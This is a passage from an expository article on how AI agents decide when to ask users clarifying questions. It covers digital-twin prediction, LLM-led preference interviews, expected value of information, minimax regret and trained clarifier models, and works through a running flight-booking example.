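Part of the problem is the model, since a simple regression that could also learn from other participants' answers to the same question got 9% from the same profiles. But the profiles also seem to be limited. Even when Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

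More information helped more in a study by Kinzinger and Hartmann. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 questions left out of the twins' profiles. Predictions improved as the twins received more answers, but the gains shrank after the most informative three-quarters. The best accuracy was 78.8%, scored by how close predictions were to the real answers, and the best correlation was 0.59. The correlation is probably so much higher than 0.20 because the test questions came from the same survey as the profiles. Someone's answers about their job and household narrow down many of their other answers about work and home life.

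Long interviews also show diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy in predicting General Social Survey answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 24 minutes of conversation, kept roughly three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over always predicting the most common answer.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) is the most relevant follow-up for an agent that buys things. It uses a part of Twin-2K-500 in which people saw 40 products with prices and said whether they would buy each one. Given a person's whole survey history, a small GPT-5.4 model predicted 56–57% of these answers correctly, not much better than a coin toss. Its accuracy rose to 62–63% when the researchers replaced the history with seven relevant answers about spending restraint and a taste for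 distinctive brands, plus a rule for applying them. When asked again, people gave the same answer 85% of the time.

This test covered only 30 people and 20 products, and the purchases were hypothetical. Deng and colleagues also shortened the profile and added a rule at the same time, using purchase data from 20 other people to choose the answers and write the rule, so the gain may owe as much to the rule as to the shorter profile. Still, seven answers with a rule did better than hundreds without one, so an agent should focus more on whether its information is relevant to the decision than on how much it has.

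Collecting whatever text a person has written is not a reliable way to avoid asking them questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave several older models people's social-media posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and longer collections didn't reliably help.

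### Interviews run by a language model

Few people would sit through a two-hour interview for a task as small as booking a flight. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tried five-minute interviews. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), has a language model ask the user questions that take earlier answers into account, then predict the user's judgements from the transcript. They tested open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions and invented examples for the user to judge. Other participants instead spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences.

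Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: saying which of 16 online articles they would like to read, judging in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which of 54 strings looked like a valid email address. GPT-4 asked the questions and then gave a probability for each judgement. If it put an 80% chance on someone wanting to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. Li and colleagues tracked how this score improved from minute to minute, so a method did better if it reached the same score sooner.

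For articles and email addresses, open-ended questions significantly outperformed written descriptions. For articles, they also outperformed having people label real examples. In the bread task, they did about as well as written descriptions. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to answer yes or no, or judge an example.

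The email result is weaker than it looks, because only the invented examples did significantly better than a model that had asked nothing, and the task concerns what people believe about email addresses, not what they want. GATE's lead over the other methods was also not always significant after the full five minutes, so part of its advantage was speed.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's minds, since people may construct preferences as they answer. Participants said yes to each test item at similar rates whether or not a model had questioned them. The questions therefore probably did not push people strongly in one direction, but they could have moved individuals in opposite directions without changing the overall rates.

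GATE keeps what it learns in a transcript. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules. CLIPR starts with example tasks that don't include the right answers and looks for differences between the options that the user hasn't yet discussed. It asks about those differences and then writes rules, such as serving drinks cold or avoiding caffeine after lunch. If its decisions later get unexpectedly worse, it can ask again. It adopts a revised rule only if the change doesn't lower its accuracy on decisions the user has already judged.

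Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, a method that infers preferences from a user's corrections. CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five questions at the start. The researchers then tested all three on 55 ambiguous requests, most of them about food and kitchens:

| Requests | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| 41 in new situations | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

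CLIPR got about two more of the 14 familiar requests right than GATE did. On the 41 new requests, its lead was less than one request and not statistically significant. CLIPR could also ask for clarification when its accuracy dropped, so the written rules may not explain all of its lead. With a simulated user who answered up to 15 questions, GATE got every familiar request right and CLIPR got 95% of them right.

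Hyk and Saisubramanian used a fixed preference profile for all three methods so that changes of mind wouldn't affect the comparison. Their study therefore tests how well each method records and applies preferences, more than whether people's answers predict what they would actually choose. Rules are practical because the user can check them. Ana could read "take the cheaper flight unless the stop is longer than three hours" and correct it in seconds, which she couldn't do with a 6,500-word transcript. In the study, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately.

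### What an interview captures and what it misses

Interviews are good at picking up facts about a person's life that allow other facts to be inferred. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the GSS questions scored and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. If a participant mentioned being a full-time student, for example, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. Interviews predicted answers about background, work, religion, class and well-being better than the survey did, but the survey was better on attitudes.

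If Ana mentions in an interview that she travels with a baby, that her employer pays for her flights or that she can't walk far between gates, the agent can use that fact in many bookings. Broad attitudes are also fairly good predictors, particularly of answers to other questions about attitudes. A short interview can capture tastes within a narrow area, such as which articles she likes to read or what she drinks with lunch, if the questions cover that area.

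An interview or questionnaire is much less likely to capture a taste that nobody asked Ana about, or one she hasn't formed yet, as with CoShop's shoppers. It is also a poor guide to the trade-offs she would make at a particular price. Ana may describe herself as careful with money and still pay €80 to avoid a stop in Frankfurt. Judging by the purchase data, her agent would probably learn more by showing her those two fares than by reading every survey answer she had ever given. In the economic games, even two hours of conversation didn't help the model predict what people did when their own money was at stake.

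## How to calculate what a question is worth

Showing Ana two fares might tell her agent more than a long interview would, but it still interrupts her. The agent should do it only if her answer is likely to improve the booking by more than the interruption costs. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate that improvement in the 1960s. The expected value of information (EVI) is how much better the agent expects its decision to turn out if it gets an answer first, before counting the cost of asking. For a question with possible answers y, and actions a to choose from,

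EVI = Σ_y P(y) × max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)]

The last term is the expected utility of the best action the agent could take now. To get the first term, the agent works out the expected utility of its best action after each possible answer, then averages these values, giving likelier answers more weight.

If Ana's agent books the cheap flight without asking, the expected utility is 82. If it asks and her answer is reliable, it books the flight she prefers, cheap or direct, and either is worth 100 to her. The question is worth the difference, 100 − 82 = 18. The same value comes from looking only at the 30% of cases where the agent would have guessed wrong. Her answer adds 60 points in those cases and nothing in the others, so it is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. The agent should ask if the interruption lowers Ana's utility by less than 18. *Value of Information* (2026) and *Rational Clarification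 by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) apply the same test to agents built on language models.

A question can be worth very little even when the agent is quite unsure. If the wrong flight were worth 95 to Ana, her answer would be worth only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. New evidence can make a question more valuable. Once the agent has found the dinner in Ana's calendar, its best guess is wrong 44% of the time, so asking is worth about 26.

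*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a test for pointless questions. A question has no positive information value if its answer would not change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its later actions would be. When GPT-5.2 asked CoShop's users to confirm what they had already said, many of its questions probably failed this test. Permission matters because an agent might be certain that Ana wants the direct flight and still need to ask before spending €200 of her money.

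### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose Ana's answer is right only 80% of the time, whichever flight she prefers. The agent then has to apply Bayes' rule to what she says:

| Ana's answer | How often she gives it | Best booking | Chance it is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cheap one" | 62% | Cheap | 90% | 94.2 |
| "The direct one" | 38% | Direct | 63% | 77.9 |

The average, weighted by how often she gives each answer, is 88, so the question is worth 6 instead of 18.

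If Ana's answers are right 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing. An answer of "direct" only brings the agent to 50–50, so it has no reason to change its booking. In this example, an answer has value only if it is more reliable than the agent's own best guess. Above 70%, the question is worth 60 × (r − 0.7), where r is the probability that Ana's answer is right. The agent can't safely assume that r is 1, because people's answers can depend on how it asks the question.

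The value does not become negative when r falls below 70%, because the agent can ignore the answer. If r is 60%, it should book the cheap flight whatever Ana says and get its usual 82. An agent that obeyed every answer would get 40 + 60 × 0.6 = 76, which is worse than not asking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and maximises expected utility always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Questions to users are not free, so asking one can still leave Ana worse off if her answer is unreliable.

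People seem to follow part of this logic without calculating it. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as one where a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, mention only some drinks or ask what the customer wanted. Not knowing whether the customer was likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink made participants more likely to ask when the list was long, and more likely to list everything when it was short.

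In a second experiment, people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction, such as getting a pot from a kitchen cabinet. They gave higher ratings when a mistake would be serious, as with breaking down a door with a sledgehammer. They also gave much higher ratings with two cabinets than with one, but no higher with three than with two. The formula predicts an increase at both steps, since a random guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three.

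### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Ana has asked for a flight, so her agent has to do something, but software that offers help unprompted can also leave the user alone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described how a system could choose between doing nothing, asking and acting. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people turn emails into calendar appointments. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

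The right choice depends on how good each option is when the user wants the appointment and when she doesn't. With some invented utilities on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 100 |
| Ask | 90 | 80 |
| Act | 100 | 20 |

If p is the probability that she wants an appointment, doing nothing has an expected utility of 40p + 100(1 − p), asking 90p + 80(1 − p) and acting 100p + 20(1 − p). Asking is as good as doing nothing when p is 2/7, or about 29%, and as good as acting when p is 6/7, or about 86%. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 86%, and act when it is higher.

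These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is busy and asking is worth 15 points less than usual, asking is best only when the probability that she wants an appointment is between 50% and 64%. If it is worth 20 points less, asking is never best, and LookOut should switch from doing nothing to acting at 57%. Higher stakes widen the range in which asking is best. If an unwanted appointment were worth 0 instead of 20, LookOut would have to be 89% sure before acting without asking. Horvitz also considered a user in a hurry, for whom it is worse if the system fails to help. If doing nothing when she wants an appointment is worth 20 instead of 40, LookOut should start asking at 22%.

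LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. A threshold is easier to choose, but Horvitz pointed out that it still implies a judgement about drawbacks and benefits. For Ana, only the threshold between asking and acting matters. If each question lowers her utility by 6 points and her answer is reliable, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, because at 90% the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 60 = 6. If she told it to ask whenever it was less than 95% sure, that would imply a loss of only 3 points per question.

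### Choosing a series of questions

Some decisions have far more than two possible outcomes. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, modelled a decision about prenatal testing with 108 outcomes. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depended on how she felt about the possible results.

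Decision analysts traditionally measure such feelings with a standard gamble. They ask whether the person would rather have a given outcome for sure or take a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability s and the worst one otherwise. They vary s until the person has no preference. If that happens when s is 0.8, the outcome has a utility of 0.8 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Doing this for every outcome takes a long time, and people get tired and make mistakes.

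Chajewska and her co-authors began instead with a prior over whole utility functions, estimated from other women's answers. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Find the best decision given the current probabilities.
2. Estimate how much worse this decision is likely to be than the one the program would recommend if it knew the woman's utilities exactly.
3. If the expected loss is below a set limit, stop and recommend the decision.
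4. Otherwise, ask the gamble question with the highest expected value of information, update the probabilities and start again.

The program can ask about one outcome before it has pinned down the utility of another. It also tends to ask about gambles far from the point where the woman would be indifferent, because those questions are easier to answer. The test used utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two limits, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations fell short of the best decision by 0.01 to 0.04 on average and by 0.28 at worst. With the stricter limit, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the worst loss fell to 0.087. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the answers came from the recorded utilities and so never contradicted one another.

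The program values each question as if it had to decide immediately after the answer. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) showed how this can go wrong. In one example, six outcomes are arranged in a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes are worth about 0.95 each to the user and the other four about 0.05 each, but the program doesn't know which two she prefers. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75 or any of six gambles, each of which gives one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability.

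Before the system asks anything, each gamble is worth about 0.35, so the safe option, worth 0.75, is best. If the system asks whether she loves the first outcome and she says yes, two pairs are still possible. A gamble on either pair is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if the other is, or 0.725 on average, so the safe option is still better. If she says no, four pairs remain and the gambles are worth less than that. Since neither answer would change the decision, the question has an expected value of zero, and so does every other single question. A system that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe option.

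But after a yes, one more question would identify the pair, and after a no, two more would be enough. The system could then choose a gamble worth 0.95. This takes 2.7 questions on average, including the first, if we ignore the small chance of a wrong answer in Boutilier's model. He deducts 0.02 per question, so the user ends up with about 0.90, well above the safe option.

To capture this, Boutilier treated elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function. At each step the system can ask a question, which costs something and gives it evidence, or make a decision, which ends the process. If b stands for the system's current probabilities, c(q) for the cost of question q and b_r for the probabilities after answer r, the value of its position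 (leaving out a discount for delay) is

V(b) = max { max_d EU(d, b), max_q [ −c(q) + Σ_r P(r | q, b) × V(b_r) ] }

The one-question method would replace V(b_r) in this formula with the expected utility of the best immediate decision. Boutilier's version also includes the option of asking again.

That makes it much harder to compute, because the system has to consider every answer to every later question. Chajewska and her co-authors knew their measure was short-sighted but considered the full calculation intractable. Boutilier could only approximate it. On a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, most of the preparation took over three hours on a computer of the time, but choosing each question afterwards took a fraction of a second. Because the approximation was too rough, his system sometimes went in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

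### Deciding without a prior

An agent with a new kind of user may have no sensible probabilities to start from. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier proposed a method that needs only limits on what the user's utilities could be. The regret of a decision is how much worse it is for the user than the best decision would have been. Under the minimax regret rule, the agent finds the largest regret each decision could lead to, given what it knows, and chooses the decision with the smallest maximum regret.

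With Ana's original numbers, the rule produces a tie, since either flight could turn out 60 points worse than the other. Suppose instead that the direct flight would be worth 70 to her even if she preferred the cheap one, because the trip would at least be comfortable. The cheap flight's maximum regret is still 60, but the direct flight's is now 30, so the minimax agent books the direct one. An agent with the 70/30 prior would book the cheap flight, which has an expected utility of 82, against 79 for the direct flight. The minimax agent avoids the worst mistake, even though that mistake is less likely.

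One way to choose questions under this rule is to pick the one whose least helpful answer would reduce the maximum regret most. In tests, this method stopped finding useful questions after at most five, because every remaining question had at least one possible answer that would not immediately reduce the maximum regret. Wang and Boutilier did much better by weighting each answer by its probability. This reintroduces a prior, but the agent uses it only to choose questions. If the prior is wrong, the agent may ask more questions than necessary, but its guarantee on maximum regret still holds.

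One of their tests was a more elaborate version of Ana's problem. The agent had to choose among 20 direct and indirect flights from Toronto to San Francisco, weighing the price and the chances of a delay, a missed connection, a slow trip to the hotel and a lost room. With a rough but reasonable prior to guide its questions, it found the best flight for each of 40 simulated travellers within four questions. But the travellers always answered correctly, and the guarantee depends on that. Each answer permanently rules out some utility functions, so one mistaken answer could rule out Ana's real one. An agent that uses Bayes' rule and allows for errors would only lower that function's probability, and later answers could raise it again.

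### When the majority's taste is a good guess

The value of information is an average over everyone the user might be. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, show what this can mean for people with unusual preferences. In their model, a task has n yes-or-no details and users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. One group might want the expensive option for every part of a holiday and the other the cheap option. Each user departs from their group's taste on any given detail with probability p. The system can ask about k of the details but can't ask which group the user is in, and it guesses the rest. If it gets B details wrong, the user's utility is

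U = n − k − B

The penalty for asking a question is therefore the same as for getting a detail wrong. Asking about a detail ensures that the system gets it right, but that benefit at most offsets the penalty for asking. A question is only worth asking if the answer also improves the system's guesses about other details.

Suppose there are ten details, the groups are the same size and p is 0.1. Without a question, the system gets half the details right, for a utility of 5. If it asks about one detail, the answer matches the user's group 90% of the time. Each of the other nine details will then agree with that answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because both follow the group's taste or both depart from it. The expected utility is 9 × 0.82 = 7.38. The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

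| Size of the larger group | p | No question | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 5.00 | 7.38 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 5.00 | 4.68 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 8.20 | 7.38 |

When p is 0.4, knowing one detail helps so little in predicting the others that the system should guess. In the last row, it should guess because nine users in ten belong to the majority, so following the majority's taste already gets 8.2 details right on average. Even if a user gives an unusual answer, the chance that they belong to the minority only rises to 50%, so the system has no reason to guess differently. Asking two or more questions can't help either, since utility would then be at most 8.

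That average of 8.2 combines nine correct details out of ten for a majority user with only one for a minority user. Asking everyone two questions would raise the minority user's utility from 1 to about 6 and lower the majority user's from 9 to about 7.1. Because there are nine times as many majority users, the average would fall to 7.0. A system that maximises average utility will therefore never ask, and Park, Donahue and Raghavan conclude that it systematically under-serves the minority.

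Much of this result comes from the large penalty for each question. If a question subtracted 0.3 of a detail from the score instead of a whole one, asking everyone one question would score 8.08, still slightly worse than guessing, but asking everyone two would score 8.42, which is better than guessing. A system that looked only one question ahead would therefore never ask any, which is Boutilier's problem again. Asking the second question only when the first answer was unusual would raise the score to 8.58. Minority users would then get nearly eight details right on average, and most majority users would answer only one question.

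A designer can also give more weight to users who do badly. The researchers do this with a parameter γ. When γ is 0, only the average matters, and as it rises, the worst-off users count for more. The system then starts to hedge by filling in some details to suit each group. When p is small, it also asks more questions at first. But as γ keeps rising, the best number of questions falls back to zero. If each question subtracts as much utility as one correct detail adds, asking about everything would leave every user with a utility of zero, so users would be equal but none would benefit.

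They then used a dataset of real preferences, in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and subtracted 0.3 from the utility for each question. The system had to work out whether a person liked each of the ten kinds. Average utility was highest with four questions, and it took at least three to do better than guessing. With γ at 5 the best number of questions rose to nine, and with γ at 10 it was best to ask about all ten. The best number didn't fall back to zero as in the theoretical model, because asking all ten questions still left a utility of 7. Someone who only wants a good recommendation would need fewer questions, because the system wouldn't have to learn about every kind she dislikes.

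### What the calculations assume

All calculations that average over possible users need a good prior. Suppose Ana's agent is 95% sure that she prefers the cheap flight when it should be only 70% sure. It will value asking at 0.05 × 60 = 3, when the correct value is 0.30 × 60 = 18. If a question costs 6, the agent will book without asking and miss a net gain of 12. An overconfident agent therefore asks too little and misses answers that might have corrected its confidence. The two-group model avoids this problem because the system in it knows the group sizes and p exactly.

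The agent also needs to know what a question costs. Boutilier gave each question a fixed cost to keep his model simple, and Park, Donahue and Raghavan used the same cost for every user. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show that a fixed cost can be wrong even for one user if several agents share her attention. In their example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While she answers one, the other has to wait, so the cost of each question depends on which other questions are waiting. They prove that no method of scoring each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. They also find that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the user can answer while it keeps working.

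The formulas also assume that a question reveals the user's preferences without changing them. In Boutilier's model, the utility function stays the same from the first question to the last, so the model can't represent constructed preferences. Suppose Ana had never thought about changing planes in Frankfurt until the agent asked whether she would mind, and now she minds. By her new preference, the direct flight is the right booking and the question saved her from a mistake. By her old one, the cheap flight was fine and the question cost her €80. The expected value of information can't settle which is true, because calculating it requires a single utility function to score the booking both with and without the question.

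## How language-model agents choose their questions

The formula for a question's value requires a list of things the user might want, a list of possible questions and a probability for each answer. Chajewska and her co-authors could estimate the probabilities for one medical decision from other women's answers, but nobody has comparable data on every task a user might give an agent. A language model can supply rough versions of all three. Some systems use these to calculate which question has the highest value while the user waits. Others use a model trained beforehand to ask good questions without this calculation.

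### One round of the calculation

*Value of Information* describes a method of the first kind. For Ana's flight, a round would go like this:

1. The agent has the language model put probabilities on what Ana might want, given the conversation so far. Here it gives 70% for the cheap flight and 30% for the direct one.
2. The agent works out the expected utility of the best booking it could make now, which is 82.
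3. The model writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Closed questions have few possible answers, so the agent can go through them all.
4. For each question, the model predicts how Ana would reply if she preferred the cheap flight, and how she would reply if she preferred the direct one. Weighting these predictions by 70 and 30 gives the probability of each reply.
5. For each possible reply, the agent adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and has the model estimate Ana's preferences again. It then finds the best booking under the new probabilities.
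6. The agent averages the results over the replies, then subtracts 82 and the cost of asking. If the best question still comes out above zero, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it books.

Suppose a question costs 6 points and the model proposes three:

| Question | Value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you pay €80 more to avoid the stop?" | 18 | 12 |
| "Is this trip for work?" | 2.4 | −3.6 |
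| "Do you prefer a window or an aisle seat?" | 0 | −6 |

The first question tells the agent which flight to book, if Ana's answer is reliable. For the second, suppose the model predicts a "yes" from 60% of travellers who prefer the direct flight and 20% of those who prefer the cheap one. Knowing the answer would raise the agent's chance of booking the right flight from 70% to 74%, which is worth 2.4 points (4% of 60). The third question doesn't help the agent choose, since both flights have window and aisle seats. The agent therefore asks the first.

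The researchers also tested the method on flights. The agent saw which flight a user had picked in each of five earlier rounds, then chose one of three new flights for them. With GPT-4.1, it scored 0.17 when it asked nothing and 0.36 when it used the calculation, which led it to ask 1.5 questions on average. An agent that always asked four questions also scored 0.36. One that asked until it was 90% confident asked 2.8 questions and scored 0.24.

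Stopping at a fixed level of confidence works badly because it doesn't account for the stakes. In one example, a correct guess was worth 1 point in an animal guessing game and 10 in a medical diagnosis. The agent that used the calculation stopped asking about the animal after eight questions, when it was 55% confident and had the right answer. A 90% threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. In the medical case, the agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions, but its leading diagnosis was wrong. It kept asking because a correct diagnosis was worth more, and it corrected itself by question 13.

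### How far to trust the model's probabilities

The researchers set the stakes and the penalty for asking by hand, and every other number in the calculation comes from the model. They checked the model's probabilities by comparing its confidence in its top guess with how often that guess was right. The two matched reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. This check covers only the top guess, while the calculation depends on the whole set of probabilities.

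Step 5 also isn't a true Bayesian update, because the model just produces new probabilities after each imagined reply. If these shift too far, a poor question can look valuable. Suppose the model becomes 90% sure of the direct flight after imagining that Ana says the trip is for work, and 95% sure of the cheap one after imagining that she says it isn't. The work question then appears to be worth about 14 points instead of 2.4, and the agent asks it needlessly. Overconfidence after imagined replies can therefore make an agent ask too much, even though overconfidence in its current guess can make it ask too little.

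The method in *Value of Information* matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But in a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash at five different penalties for asking, it lost at the two highest, and at the highest it did worse than asking nothing. An agent with correct probabilities should not do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because it would ask only when it expected to gain.

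*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that when models form beliefs from a conversation, they put too much weight on a few possibilities and often suggest ones that earlier answers have already ruled out. The method therefore has the model generate a varied batch of possibilities and test each against every answer so far. It discards those that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely. The test allows for some uncertainty, but a misleading answer can still rule out Ana's real preference, as it can with minimax regret.

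This filtering made a large difference when GPT-4o played 20 Questions to identify an animal. GPT-4o succeeded 93% of the time with BED-LLM, but 25% of the time when BED-LLM used the model's raw beliefs instead of the filtered ones. When simply prompted to ask informative questions, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time.

Choudhury and colleagues also found that an agent's success depends on which probabilities it takes from the model. A model can more easily predict how a particular kind of person would answer than infer from an answer what the person is like. When they based the calculation on such inferences, success on animals fell from 93% to 70%. *Value of Information* uses the model's predictions in step 4 and its inferences in step 5. An agent could replace the model's inferences by applying Bayes' rule to the predictions.

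Another way to make the estimates easier is to consider only uncertainty about the inputs a software tool requires. A booking tool, for example, might need a date, a cabin class and a payment card. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, model the agent's uncertainty about these inputs and use it to decide what to ask and when to stop. They argue that agents without such a model ask too much about minor details and too little about critical ones.

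### Information is not the same as value

BED-LLM doesn't calculate how much a question would improve a decision. It chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should most reduce its uncertainty about the user. If θ stands for what the user wants, y for the answer and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the gain is

EIG = H[p(y)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ)]

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew what the user wanted. Asking Ana about her favourite ice cream scores high on both, so the gain in information about her flight is zero. Asking her which flight she prefers has a gain of 0.88 bits if her answer is reliable, because the answer is uncertain now but would be certain if the agent knew her preference. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.)

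That 0.88 would stay the same if the wrong flight were worth 95 to her instead of 40, but the value of asking would fall from 18 points to 1.5. Information gain also ignores the burden of asking. It suits a game with a fixed number of questions, but an agent that can stop asking at any time needs another way to decide when to stop.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether BED-LLM could learn a user's taste in films. The agent asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. A second model, playing a user with a written profile, rated the recommendations. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. A taste in films is vaguer than the definite properties of an animal and harder to list as a set of possibilities.

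### Training a model to ask

These calculations take many calls to the model before the user sees a question. Training does that work in advance. The model practises on simulated users, and a reward reinforces the behaviour that led to good results, so what the model learns depends on what the reward measures.

STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) used an "oracle", a model that knew what the simulated user wanted. The method selected the practice conversations that made the oracle's response most likely. CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulated how a conversation might continue, and its reward combined task success, efficiency and how engaging the conversation was.

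Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used information gain as a reward. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to watch an agent handle simulated customer service for a shop, then tested it on new shop tasks and on airline tasks. Whenever the agent used a tool, the clarifier could put a question to the customer or stay silent. If G is a written description of what the customer really wanted, L its length in tokens (words or parts of words), x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, the reward was

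R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

A question earned a positive reward if the exchange raised the probability that the clarifier assigned to the customer's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero, and a distracting question could earn a negative reward. The method requires the true goal during training but not afterwards.

Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to about 27% and asked 1.2 questions per task. The reported gain is 3.7 percentage points, though the results for the individual agents average 3.4. For the agent examined most closely, built on Qwen3-8B, missing information was only a minor cause of failure. The agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without clarification, 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 18% when it received the customer's full intent at the start, so asking could hardly have added more. When the clarifier was rewarded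 for questions that another model judged to be good, rather than for information gain, success on airline tasks was 8% instead of 17.3%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so that is a difference of four or five tasks.

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, made underspecified requests from detailed descriptions of photographs. They split each description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them and turned the rest into an ordinary request for an image. An assistant built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who had the whole description, then wrote its own description. The reward was the share of the hidden details that the assistant's description included.

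With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share of details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When no questions were allowed, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses. The trained assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer, and the share it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Its training had rewarded it for using a set number of questions well but had not rewarded it for choosing that number.

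Pranav and colleagues then had 76 people describe a photograph to the assistant and answer its questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant's questions improved the final description about twice as much as the untrained assistant's, measured by similarity to a full description of the photograph. People also answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, 2.8 per image instead of 4.9, although the questions and answers were longer. This is good evidence that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real people. But the participants could find any answer by looking at the photograph, whereas Ana has no picture of her ideal trip to consult.

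The reward can also cover the decision to ask. *HiL Bench* withholds information that an agent needs for a task and measures whether the agent notices. In the same study, a 32-billion-parameter model became better at judging when it needed help after training on a reward based on an F1 score, which normally penalises both unnecessary and missed questions.

### Finding the facts that matter

In most of these tests, nearly every hidden detail matters. An agent working for someone also has to recognise which details don't. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark built around this problem. Its 43 tasks include planning delivery routes, staff rotas and production. The agent receives a request and a set of records, but an operator knows facts that the records lack. For instance, one vehicle may have to be back by 10:00 today instead of 11:40.

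For each hidden fact, optimisation software calculates how much not knowing it could cost. A plan's loss ranges from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The cost of not knowing fact h is

Δ_h = min over plans x of max { loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }

This is the minimax regret rule again. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the agent loses nothing by not asking. In a task about blending ingredients for sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend remains best, so learning the price early would not increase the profit. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about it.

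Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the plan with "twins" that sound just as important but don't change it. For example, if an earlier return time for one vehicle changes the plan, its twin might be an earlier return time for a second vehicle that would be back in time anyway. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about the first vehicle and ignore the second.

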